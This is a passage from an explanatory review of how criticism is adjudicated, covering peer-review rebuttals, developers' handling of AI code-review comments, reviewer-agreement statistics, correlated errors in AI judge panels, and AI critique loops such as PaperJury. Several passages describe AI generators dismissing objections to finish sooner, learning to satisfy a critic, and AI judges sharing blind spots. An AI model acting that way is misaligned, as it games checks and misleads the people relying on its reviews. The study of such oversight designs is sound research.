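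Here, a comment is labeled "valid" if the author conceded the point, whether or not the paper has the fault. In a test sample of 1,000 comments, 864 had this label. Reviewers may be right that often, but authors who want a higher score also have a reason to agree, and conceding a minor point does them little harm. They probably have the opposite incentive when a criticism could get the paper rejected. The labels would then overstate the validity of minor comments and understate the validity of the most serious ones, and a critic trained on them could learn to raise objections that authors willingly accept.

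Mun and colleagues acknowledge that rebuttal incentives shape the replies, but they don't measure by how much. The labels have other weaknesses. Two annotators agreed on 87.4% of 111 validity labels, which was no better than chance because nearly all the labels were "valid". A promise to revise also counts as action, whether or not the author kept it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for science, treats the gap between promised and actual revisions as part of the central challenge for rebuttals, which should both persuade and lead to real changes.

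### Developers and their AI reviewers

Software developers now rule on AI criticism of their code every day. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,791 comments by AI reviewers from 342 open-source Python projects. They compared the three tools with enough data. Developers resolved 72.9% of the comments from Copilot, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex. (The paper says its sample ends in December 2023. That is probably a mistake, since it dates the newest of the tools to December 2024.)

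A comment counts as resolved if someone marked the discussion as resolved on GitHub. In about 84% of these cases, that person was the developer who had submitted the code, so developers were usually judging criticism of their own work. Resolving a comment doesn't prove that the code changed, since developers can also close comments that they think are wrong or don't plan to act on.

Nor is an unresolved comment thereby a valid one. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 had received a reply. The researchers read 470 of these discussions and sorted them by what the developer said:

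| Developer's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but didn't mark it as resolved | 114 |
| The code is like this on purpose | 112 |
| The comment is wrong | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| Needs more discussion | 36 |
| Passed the task to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Put it off until later | 25 |
| Acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| The code already deals with this | 12 |
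| Not worth attention | 11 |
| Unclassified | 4 |

In nearly a quarter of these discussions, the developer had accepted the criticism. In another 79, the developer said that the comment was wrong or that the code already dealt with the problem. Counting every unresolved comment as a wrongful dismissal would therefore badly overstate how often developers reject valid criticism. But the unresolved comments weren't all false alarms, since developers who put off a fix or accepted a trade-off often admitted that the comment had a point. For the roughly 14,600 comments without a reply, the developer may have judged the comment wrong, decided that it wasn't worth the effort, or never read it.

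The developers' explanations, like the replies to CodeRabbit, aren't proof, because nobody independently checked the code. Convenience also seems to influence the decision. Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that came with a ready-made code change and on 64.6% of those without one. Still, the comment features that Cynthia and colleagues measured predicted the outcome only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.58), so most of what drives these decisions remains unexplained.

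In principle, whoever merges a proposed change acts as its editor. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 changes written by coding agents. Where AI tools were the only reviewers, they commented but never formally approved a change or requested a revision. Projects merged 45.2% of the changes that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed in the same way. This doesn't show that human review made the changes better, since people may prefer to review changes they already want.

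Often nobody visibly fills the editor's role. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that 61% of 33,596 changes written by AI agents received no review. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI agents. More than a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check. A record of review activity is therefore weak evidence that a person judged the code or any criticism of it.

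### How far does the comparison with AI loops go?

Human authors face the same basic problem as AI generators. Both know things the critic doesn't, write the next version themselves, and tend to judge in their own favour. But human authors work under restraints that most AI loops lack.

Scientists who publish a paper with a known flaw risk their reputation among colleagues, and this may be a large part of why eLife's authors revise without being forced to. A generator has no career to protect, so eLife's results are poor evidence that it would behave as well with the same freedom.

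For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners about code written by AI. Respondents didn't reject such code outright, but they wanted a contributor who would answer questions and an identifiable owner once the code was merged. They judged newcomers more by their conduct in the current review than by their profiles. An AI agent can answer questions promptly, but a person or organisation still has to take responsibility for the code.

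The public record is easier to copy. eLife and F1000Research publish the objections next to the paper, so readers can decide whether the author was right to dismiss them. An AI system could attach the dismissed criticisms and its reasons to the final draft. This would help the user, but it wouldn't necessarily make the generator more careful, because exposure has no consequences for it unless its training penalises bad dismissals.

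Authors also remember old reviews and may meet the same reviewer again, whereas a model often starts each task with no memory of the last one. But copies of a model share the same tendencies, so developers who measure how one model handles criticism learn something about a huge number of future rulings. An editor learns much less about authors in general by studying one of them.

Finally, AI loops are much faster than journal review. The first review in Stephen's sample arrived about 52 days after submission on average, and Adamson notes that authors sometimes can't do the requested work because funding is limited or they have moved to another lab. Effort is less often a good reason to refuse when an agent can rerun an analysis in minutes, so an AI loop should accept fewer refusals on those grounds than a journal does. The speed also makes it impractical for a person to rule on every refusal,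 so AI systems that copy the editor's role tend to give it to another model.

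## How far do independent judges agree that a criticism is valid?

Giving the decision to a neutral expert removes the author's bias, but neutral experts often disagree with each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), pairs of scientists independently judged 908 criticisms of research papers and agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. In most of these agreements, both scientists accepted the criticism. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time. A second expert is therefore much less likely to confirm a ruling that dismisses a criticism than one that upholds it.

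### Measuring agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high by chance. If two judges each pick 90 of the same 100 criticisms at random and call them valid, they will both say "valid" about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "invalid" about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on about 82% of the criticisms.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

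*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each gave "valid" verdicts at random, at the same overall rate as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two judges in the example agreed on 91% of criticisms, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5.

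*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. With two possible verdicts, the estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "valid" verdicts. It assumes that judges guess only on hard cases, and that a lopsided split suggests few cases were hard. In the example, chance agreement is then 18% instead of 82%, and the same 91% agreement gives an AC1 of 0.89.

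For scores, such as ratings from 1 to 10, researchers often measure agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than between the judges. When judges score papers, a value of 0.34 means that about a third of the variation comes from differences between the papers.

### Agreement on whole papers

Most research on *inter-reviewer reliability*, which is how far independent reviewers of the same item agree, concerns whole papers. A meta-analysis by Bornmann and two colleagues covered 48 studies of journal review and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17 (reported in Bornmann, 2014, *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*). More recent figures from computer science are no better. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports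 a correlation of 0.31 between reviewers' overall scores at ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language processing conferences, and cites correlations of 0.14 and 0.18 for ICLR.

The NeurIPS machine learning conference has twice measured how much this affects decisions. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report both experiments:

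| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.35 (1 − 23.0 ÷ 35.1), and the 2014 figures to about 0.31. Both are well above the average of 0.17 for individual reviewers, as expected when each committee combines several reviews with a discussion. The 2021 figure slightly overstates agreement because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

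Two committees can disagree on only 23% of papers and still reverse half of each other's acceptances, because acceptances are rare. In 2021 the two committees accepted 206 and 195 papers, so their 203 disagreements affected a large share of the acceptances but a small share of the rejections. They agreed even less at a stricter threshold, picking 29 and 25 papers for special presentations with only three in common. In general, rarer verdicts are harder to reproduce at a given level of reliability, and when critics are mostly right, the rare verdict is "invalid".

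*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates from public scores that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. Only a conference that duplicates its reviews can measure this rate directly. For the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, the main version of the method gave 21.9%, while the measured rate was 26.6%, so the real rate at ICLR may be somewhat higher than estimated.

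### Does it help to ask only about validity?

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, conclude in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the inconsistency comes from subjectivity in reviewers' assessments. Reviewers might therefore agree more if they ignored questions of taste, such as whether a result is exciting, and judged only whether the science is sound.

The journal PLOS ONE asks reviewers to do this. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, analysed the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted there. The intraclass correlation was about 0.19 in each of the first two rounds of review and 0.20 in the third. (It rose to 0.56 in the fourth, which few manuscripts reach.)

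Measured by intraclass correlation, the reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' study, who judged only validity, agreed less (0.192) than reviewers usually do (0.34 in the meta-analysis). Teplitskiy and colleagues instead compare their main measure, 0.193, with the meta-analysis's average kappa of 0.17 and find the two strikingly similar. The intraclass correlation is the better comparison because their main measure gives partial credit for near misses on a four-step scale, and its value almost equals their own intraclass correlation.

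The data come from one journal in one field, and some reviewers may have ignored the instruction. The researchers also changed 3% of the decisions at random to protect confidentiality, which would lower agreement slightly. Still, the result does not support the idea that experts will agree once they consider only validity.

Reviewers disagreed partly because some were closer to the authors than others in the co-authorship network. Reviewers who had once written a paper with one of the authors had a predicted 7.1% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20.4% for the most distant reviewers. Those who had only shared a co-author with an author were also more lenient than reviewers further away, although they had little to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that scientists close in this network tend to share views about what counts as good method. If so, an adjudicator with no stake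 in the work can still lean towards its author.

Reviewers' scores may correlate poorly because the reviewers notice different faults, even if they would accept each other's objections. In the study by Kim and colleagues, only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review of the same paper. Researchers therefore have to show judges the same criticism to find out how far they agree on its validity.

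### How often critics are right

Kim and colleagues did this on a large scale, using 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals that each had published peer reviews and a public pre-review manuscript. Three AI agents, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts with access to the supplementary files and code. The researchers split all the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, which 45 scientists in matching fields spent 469 hours rating.

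The scientists first decided whether the main point of a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance on a three-level scale. If it was at least marginally significant, they also decided whether the critic had given enough evidence.

| Critic | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
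| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

These are averages over papers. The AI critics made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often significant. The comparison has some weaknesses. The scientists chose the top-rated and lowest-rated reviewers after rating the criticisms, so part of the gap between those two comes from how they were chosen. The rating sheet also showed which reviews were by AI. The AI critics could make at most five criticisms per paper, which probably pushed them towards the important ones.

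Some of the incorrect criticisms were easy to refute. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality in China hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied that lines 489–496 of the paper describe the correction. Other criticisms were harder to classify. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper didn't document its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because the CERN collaboration keeps such material internal and nobody expects authors to publish it. Since the details are missing, the criticism is valid in the sense used here, but another expert might well have marked it as incorrect.

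### When two scientists judge the same criticism

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated every criticism. The table shows how often the two agreed.

| Question | Criticisms | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| – criticisms by humans | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| – criticisms by AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
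| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The two scientists agreed that 743 criticisms were correct and that 36 were incorrect, and they disagreed on the other 129. Across all 1,816 verdicts, 88.9% were "correct". These verdicts give a kappa of 0.28, which counts as "fair" by a common convention, and an AC1 of 0.82, which counts as "almost perfect".

If both scientists in each pair said "correct" at this rate, the published figures can be reproduced:

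- **Kappa:** chance agreement is 0.889² + 0.111², or 80.3%. The scientists' 85.8% is only a little higher, so kappa is (85.8 − 80.3) ÷ (100 − 80.3), or 0.28.
- **AC1:** chance agreement is 2 × 0.889 × 0.111, or 19.7%. AC1 is then (85.8 − 19.7) ÷ (100 − 19.7), or 0.82.

Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. That is reasonable if the question is how often two experts would give the same verdict on a typical criticism. But an adjudicator's job is largely to identify the criticisms that should be dismissed, and AC1 gives little information about how well experts agree on those.

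This can be calculated directly from the counts, without assuming equal rates. The scientists gave 201 "incorrect" verdicts, counting two for each of the 36 criticisms they both rejected and one for each of the 129 on which they split. The other scientist agreed with only 72 of the 201, or 36%. This is still much better than chance, since a second judge who guessed at the same overall rate would have agreed with 11%. For "correct" verdicts, the other scientist agreed 92% of the time.

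The published kappas imply, again assuming equal rates, that the second scientist agreed with about 54% of the "incorrect" verdicts on AI criticisms but only about 20% of those on human ones. Perhaps more of the AI critics' mistakes were like the one about air quality, which anyone can recognize as wrong after finding the right lines. A human reviewer's vague remark leaves more room for interpretation. This is mildly encouraging for AI loops, since their critics are usually models.

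Some of the disagreement may also come from the rating sheet's instructions. Scientists had to mark a criticism as incorrect if any part of it was wrong, but they had no training session to settle how strictly to apply this rule. Two scientists who understood a long criticism the same way could easily give it different verdicts if one detail was wrong.

### Which of the two is right?

Low agreement on dismissals shows that experts are inconsistent, but it can't show how often a dismissal is wrong. If the scientists make mistakes independently and at the same rates, the counts above fit two very different situations.

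At one extreme, the scientists never reject a good criticism but miss most of the bad ones. In that case, about 31% of all the criticisms are incorrect, each scientist catches 36% of those, and every dismissal is right. At the other extreme, the scientists catch every bad criticism but also reject 8% of the good ones. Then only about 3% of the criticisms are incorrect, and 70% of the dismissals are mistakes. The truth is presumably somewhere in between.

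This affects whether it makes sense to dismiss a criticism only if two judges reject it. In this sample, that rule would have cut dismissals from 11% of criticisms to 4%. If the scientists mostly overlook bad criticisms, the rule would accept more of them and gain nothing. If they mostly reject good ones, it would raise the share of dismissals that are correct from about 30% to 84%. Finding out which is true would require determining whether a sample of disputed criticisms is valid, for example by running the analysis that the critic said would fail.

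### Agreement on what matters

The scientists gave the same significance rating to only 59.9% of the criticisms that both had called correct. Their raw agreement on correctness was much higher, but the kappas are almost the same (0.31 and 0.28), so experts seem to be about equally unreliable on both questions once chance agreement is removed. Chance produces less agreement on significance because it had three levels and the ratings were spread more evenly across them.

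The raw figure still matters in practice because a system that acts only on significant criticisms would often act on different ones depending on which expert rated them. Of the 908 criticisms, both scientists rated only 277 (31%) as correct, significant and well supported.

### How much do extra judges help?

If one judge is unreliable, a system can average several. The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of *k* judges, where *r* is the reliability of one:

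*reliability of the panel = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)*

The result is the expected correlation between this panel's average scores and those of another panel of the same size. With the meta-analysis's 0.34 as the starting value, the result for three judges is (3 × 0.34) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.34), or 0.61.

| Judges | If one judge has 0.19 (PLOS ONE) | If one judge has 0.34 (meta-analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
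| 3 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The first few judges help most. Going from one judge to three adds 0.27 in the right-hand column, while going from five to ten adds 0.12. For verdicts on single criticisms, using the kappa of 0.28 as a rough substitute for *r* gives 0.54 for three judges and 0.66 for five.

The NeurIPS experiment allows a rough check. Before any discussion, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.575. Huang found that papers there usually had four reviewers, so the formula implies a reliability of about 0.25 for a single reviewer, which is between the two starting points in the table. The correlation between final scores was only slightly higher, at 0.586, which was too low to make decisions consistent. For half of the accepted papers, acceptance still depended on which committee reviewed them.

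The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If all the judges on a panel share a misconception, they will agree with each other, and so will the next panel. The formula will then give a high reliability for a panel that is consistently wrong, which is the main problem with panels of AI judges.

### Why AI panels gain less

Evidence that AI reviewers think alike often comes from comparing the objections they raise. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of these pairs, against 3% for two humans. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were about half as long, and shorter lists can match in a larger share of pairs. Two identical lists of four criticisms match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%), while two identical lists of nine match in 9 of 81 (11%). The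 AI reviewers still overlapped far more than the humans did. But this measures whether reviewers notice the same faults, and two judges who do might still disagree about whether someone else's objection is valid.

The more relevant question is whether AI judges make the same mistakes when they rule on the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

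*effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)*

Here *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The denominator has the same form as in the Spearman-Brown formula, but in that formula correlation between judges indicates reliability, whereas correlation between their errors makes a panel less useful. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent votes if their errors are independent, but to only 2.2 if the correlation is 0.39. At that correlation, even an infinite panel would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, votes.

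The value of 0.39 comes from nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A panel of equally error-prone judges whose errors were independent would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time, which would be almost impossible if their errors were independent.

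Human annotators on Kohli's three datasets were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, and the models between 2.2 and 2.5. This comparison probably favours the humans, since the correct answer was defined as whatever most people chose. If the models all read an ambiguous sentence in a way that most people don't, that counts as a shared error even if their reading is defensible.

Stronger models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and compared several panels on the same 400 pairs:

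| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models come from different companies, but together they were equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent judges. Across all six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among the three Gemini models (0.40), so using judges from several providers added little independence here. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of 21 AI judge configurations that check product data for online shops, errors were less correlated across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), but the whole panel was still equivalent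 to only about 2.6 independent votes.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, a panel mixing strong and weak models had the highest number of effective votes, but the three frontier models alone were slightly more accurate on these pairs. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). Effective votes measure how much independent information a panel contains, so a weak judge can increase them by making different mistakes from the other judges. A developer choosing between one much better judge and several independent but poor ones should often pick the better judge.

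A panel can still outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did, but Kohli's barely matched its best member on one dataset and did worse than the best on the other two. In all three studies, unanimous agreement among AI judges is much weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

### AI judges on scientific criticism

None of those panels judged criticisms of a piece of work. Kim and colleagues come closest, because they also had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated. Each model could open the paper's files and search the web, but could not read the published version.

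| Pair of judges | Agreed on correctness | Agreed on significance |
|---|---|---|
| Two scientists | 85.8% | 59.9% |
| A scientist and an AI judge | 81.5–87.9% | 54.0–64.5% |
| Two AI judges | 88.8–92.0% | 85.3–89.3% |

An AI judge agreed with a scientist about as often as another scientist did. If scientists are the standard, that is a good result for a single AI judge. But the AI judges agreed with each other much more, especially on significance, so they seem to share a standard that the scientists don't. The researchers say they can't tell which standard is closer to the truth. Either way, a second AI judge would mostly repeat the first. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found a similar pattern in old Swedish fellowship applications, where different models' scores correlated at 0.34 with each other but at 0.22 with experts'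 scores.

The overall agreement rate again doesn't show how often dismissals are wrong. The researchers examined GPT-5.4's mistakes on the 779 criticisms where both scientists had given the same verdict on correctness. It wrongly dismissed 41 of the 743 that both scientists called correct (6%) and wrongly accepted 13 of the 36 that both called incorrect (36%), giving a balanced accuracy of about 0.79. But because valid criticisms were so common, most of its dismissals were wrong (41 of 64).

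In most of these wrongful dismissals, GPT-5.4 found something in the paper that partly answered the objection and treated the whole objection as refuted. In one case, a reviewer asked the authors to report the sample size for each analysis in a consistent place. GPT-5.4 rejected this because the paper usually gave the sample sizes somewhere in the text, but the reviewer's point was that it did so inconsistently. The researchers suggest splitting a criticism into its claims and checking each one, which seems worth trying.

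They also argue that GPT-5.4 was stricter with human critics than with AI critics, since humans wrote 29 of the 41 criticisms it wrongly dismissed. But humans also wrote 63% of the criticisms that both scientists accepted, so about 26 of the 41 would be expected if GPT-5.4 treated both groups equally, and the difference could easily be chance.

A system that could predict which criticisms experts would disagree about could use extra judges only for those, but the models weren't good at this. Kim and colleagues asked them to predict the two scientists' combined verdict, including any disagreement, from ten possible outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 44.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%. The most common outcome was that both scientists called the criticism correct but disagreed about its significance, and always guessing that outcome would have been right 32.8% of the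 time.

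## How does independent adjudication work in an AI loop?

An independent adjudicator can be a second copy of the generator. Because the copy may repeat the generator's mistakes, designers have added further safeguards. The most thorough system so far holds a trial for each serious criticism. Experts agreed with 88.7% of its verdicts and 68.1% of those from a simpler loop run by a model judge. Another system sends some disputes back to the generator's own model, although its designers say they ruled this out.

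### What independence requires

An adjudicator is more independent if it has a fresh context, runs on a different model, can't see who wrote what, and has no incentive to get the job finished. Its ruling also has to be binding, or the generator can ignore it. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

A critic with a fresh context can catch flaws that a critic with a history misses. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it. The critic remembers earlier rounds so that it can track changes, but the system wipes that memory every three rounds and releases a proof only if a critic with no history accepts it. On one research problem, the critic with a history accepted flawed versions in seven rounds. The fresh critic rejected all of them, and human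 referees later found the proof incomplete too.

This fits Song's finding that a review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the same session but didn't clearly do better than a first review. The bias may build up as the session's history grows.

When the author and critic are copies of the same model, a fresh context doesn't remove the blind spots they share. In Schmitt and colleagues' system, a critic accepted a wrong proof that relied on a claim its references didn't support. On another problem, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees considered correct apart from minor revisions. Two other outputs solved an easier problem than the one the mathematicians had asked about. A critic that misreads the question the same way the author did is unlikely to notice this kind of error.

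A fresh context also removes useful knowledge, such as which apparent flaws the user asked for. Song tested how well fresh reviewers found planted errors. A reviewer that also received the original instructions scored 23.8%, compared with 28.6% for one that saw only the finished work, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions didn't seem to help with that task, but an adjudicator ruling on a disputed design choice would need them more.

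Using a different model should help with shared blind spots. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on a month-long search for software flaws. Ten reviewing agents, including a senior arbiter, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw that didn't exist. In another part of the project, a critic from a different model family found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that reviewers from a single family had approved. Another reviewer from the original family might also have found some of these errors, so this is only weak evidence for changing families. Hossain and colleagues found that judges kept making the same errors across different families, prompt styles and training seeds.

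A separate agent found the OpenSSL mistake by compiling the library and testing it. *SetupX* (2026) makes such tests part of the ruling. After an agent sets up a software project, a "prosecutor" lists possible failures, and a separate "judge" runs one or two commands of its own to confirm or dismiss each charge. When a criticism is testable, running a test is probably more useful than getting another opinion.

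Hiding authorship protects against two opposite biases, favoring another's answer and favoring one's own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of the same model answer a question, see one other copy's answer, and answer again. When two copies disagreed, the researchers counted how often a copy adopted the other's answer and how often it kept its own. Identical copies should do both about equally often on average. When labels showed whose answer was whose, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted the other answer far more often than it kept its own, with a gap of 0.608 between the two rates on a broad knowledge test. Without labels, the gap was 0.024.

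The models tested were more often too deferential to the other agent than too stubborn. An adjudicator that knows which text is the criticism could therefore favour the critic as easily as the generator. The tested models were fairly old and small, however. Removing the label also won't help much if the adjudicator recognises its own writing.

A model's instructions can affect it much as a deadline would. If its task is to deliver a finished report, it can finish sooner by dismissing the remaining objections. The simplest remedy is to have the adjudicator only judge objections and let someone else decide when to stop.

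Instructions alone may not keep the roles apart. PaperJury, the trial system described below, tells its agents to judge only the quoted text because agents with access to files sometimes read other files. *Artificial Organisations* is stricter and doesn't give its critic the function that lists the source documents, so the critic can't excuse an unclear passage on the grounds that the sources support it.

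### When should a ruling bind?

When an adjudicator's ruling is binding, its mistakes take effect just as its good decisions do. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measured this with tasks that had a known best answer. Each proposal selected one of seven policies. The policy had to respect a limit that protected one group, and the best policy within that limit was the one that served everyone most closely. A reviewing model then recommended keeping or replacing the proposal.

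Ali applied two rules to the same reviews. Under "broad override", the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. The "evidence gate" effectively made code the adjudicator, because the recommendation took effect only if the code could confirm, from figures the reviewer had to supply, that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement didn't.

With broad override, the reviewers spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals. This happened with both models in the study, Qwen3 8B and Mistral Small 24B. The gate prevented all of this damage and blocked only two improvements by Qwen and six by Mistral. On a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, the gate did much more harm. When a proposal respected the limits but wasn't the best available, broad override led to the best choice in 51% of cases with Qwen and 87.5% with Mistral. The gate blocked all of these improvements because the proposals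 hadn't broken any rules.

The right rule therefore depends on the criticism. An evidence gate suits faults that code can check, such as an exceeded budget, but it would block a valid complaint that an argument is weak. Broad override makes more sense when the adjudicator has been shown to be good and the drafts are often wrong.

Giving the reviewer an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate affected the two models in opposite ways. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals in this test but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct ones. Both models are small by current standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

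A binding ruling can also come from a party that isn't independent. In *CAF-Gen*, the errors and warnings that the critic reports force a revision, and the generator can't contest them. The critic accepted 34.6% of first drafts and 91.3% of drafts within five rounds. The increase shows that the generator learned to satisfy the critic. But the researchers had no reference answers for the features the generator added, so some of the changes may have been wrong.

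### A trial for serious criticisms

*PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks computer science papers before submission. People write the papers. Models criticise them, rule on the criticisms and draft corrections, while ordinary code runs the procedure.

The researchers give an example of the kind of fault they want to catch. A paper's ablation table, which shows how a method performs when parts of it are removed, lists a result as the best on a benchmark. Three pages later, a breakdown by domain shows a higher number for a method labeled a baseline. Each table is consistent on its own, so a reader has to remember both to notice the conflict. The researchers don't describe a trial of this criticism, but the system's rules determine most of what would happen to it.

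First, code divides the paper into passages with permanent labels, and the system draws up a fixed list of the paper's central claims. Two to four critics, normally three, then read the whole paper. The project's instruction file, which the account u7079256 published as *PaperJury*, requires them to quote word for word the passage behind each objection. The system merges duplicate objections and enters each criticism in a ledger with its evidence, then later adds the verdict and any edits. The criticism about the two tables would keep the same entry in every round, so it could be tracked throughout.

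Fixed rules then determine which criticisms go to trial. The critics label each objection major or minor, and mechanical or substantive. If they disagree, the merged criticism gets the more serious label. Only criticisms that are both major and substantive go to trial, and the others go to a polishing step that takes fewer resources. The conflict between the tables would get a trial if at least one critic called it major and substantive. The rules are predictable, but they depend on the critics' labels, so a serious fault gets no trial if every critic who notices it calls it minor.

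At the trial, a defending agent reads the whole paper and argues against the criticism. It might find that the tables don't conflict, because the first averages over all domains and the baseline wins in only one of them. Five jurors separately assess the charge from local evidence, without relying much on the critic's framing. In this example, the evidence would have to include both tables, since a juror who saw only one would find nothing wrong.

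Code counts the votes. According to the instruction file, at least four of the five jurors must return a usable vote, and one side needs more than 60% of those votes to win. A 4–1 vote therefore decides the case, but a 3–2 vote gives the majority exactly 60%, so the case goes to a jury of twelve. If all twelve vote, eight must agree.

The larger jury may add less than it seems to. If the jurors' errors were as correlated as those of the models in Kohli's panel, five jurors would be equivalent to 2.0 independent votes and twelve to 2.3. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, but they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Changing how the code counts votes therefore probably wouldn't help much either. PaperJury separates its jurors by controlling what each one sees, but they can still share a misconception.

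After the trial, the system drops the criticism as invalid, corrects the paper, or refers the matter to the author. Referral is needed because no edit can resolve some valid criticisms, such as one that calls for a new experiment. If the jury upheld the criticism that the tables conflict, the system could clarify a misleading caption. But it couldn't quietly withdraw the claim to the best result if that claim was on the fixed list, so the author would probably have to decide.

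Code also controls when the loop stops. The loop can end once the ledger has no open major criticisms other than those waiting for the author, and it never runs for more than five rounds.

### How often experts agreed with the verdicts

Wang and colleagues tested PaperJury on 12 papers about computer vision, language processing and machine learning. Experts labelled a sample of the criticisms without seeing the system's verdicts. The counts in the last column were calculated from the published rates.

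| PaperJury's verdict | Criticisms checked | Expert couldn't tell | Expert agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 43 | 4 | 34 of 39 (87.2%) |
| Fix | 73 | 4 | 63 of 69 (91.3%) |
| Refer to the author | 51 | 8 | 37 of 43 (86.0%) |
| All | 167 | 16 | 134 of 151 (88.7%) |

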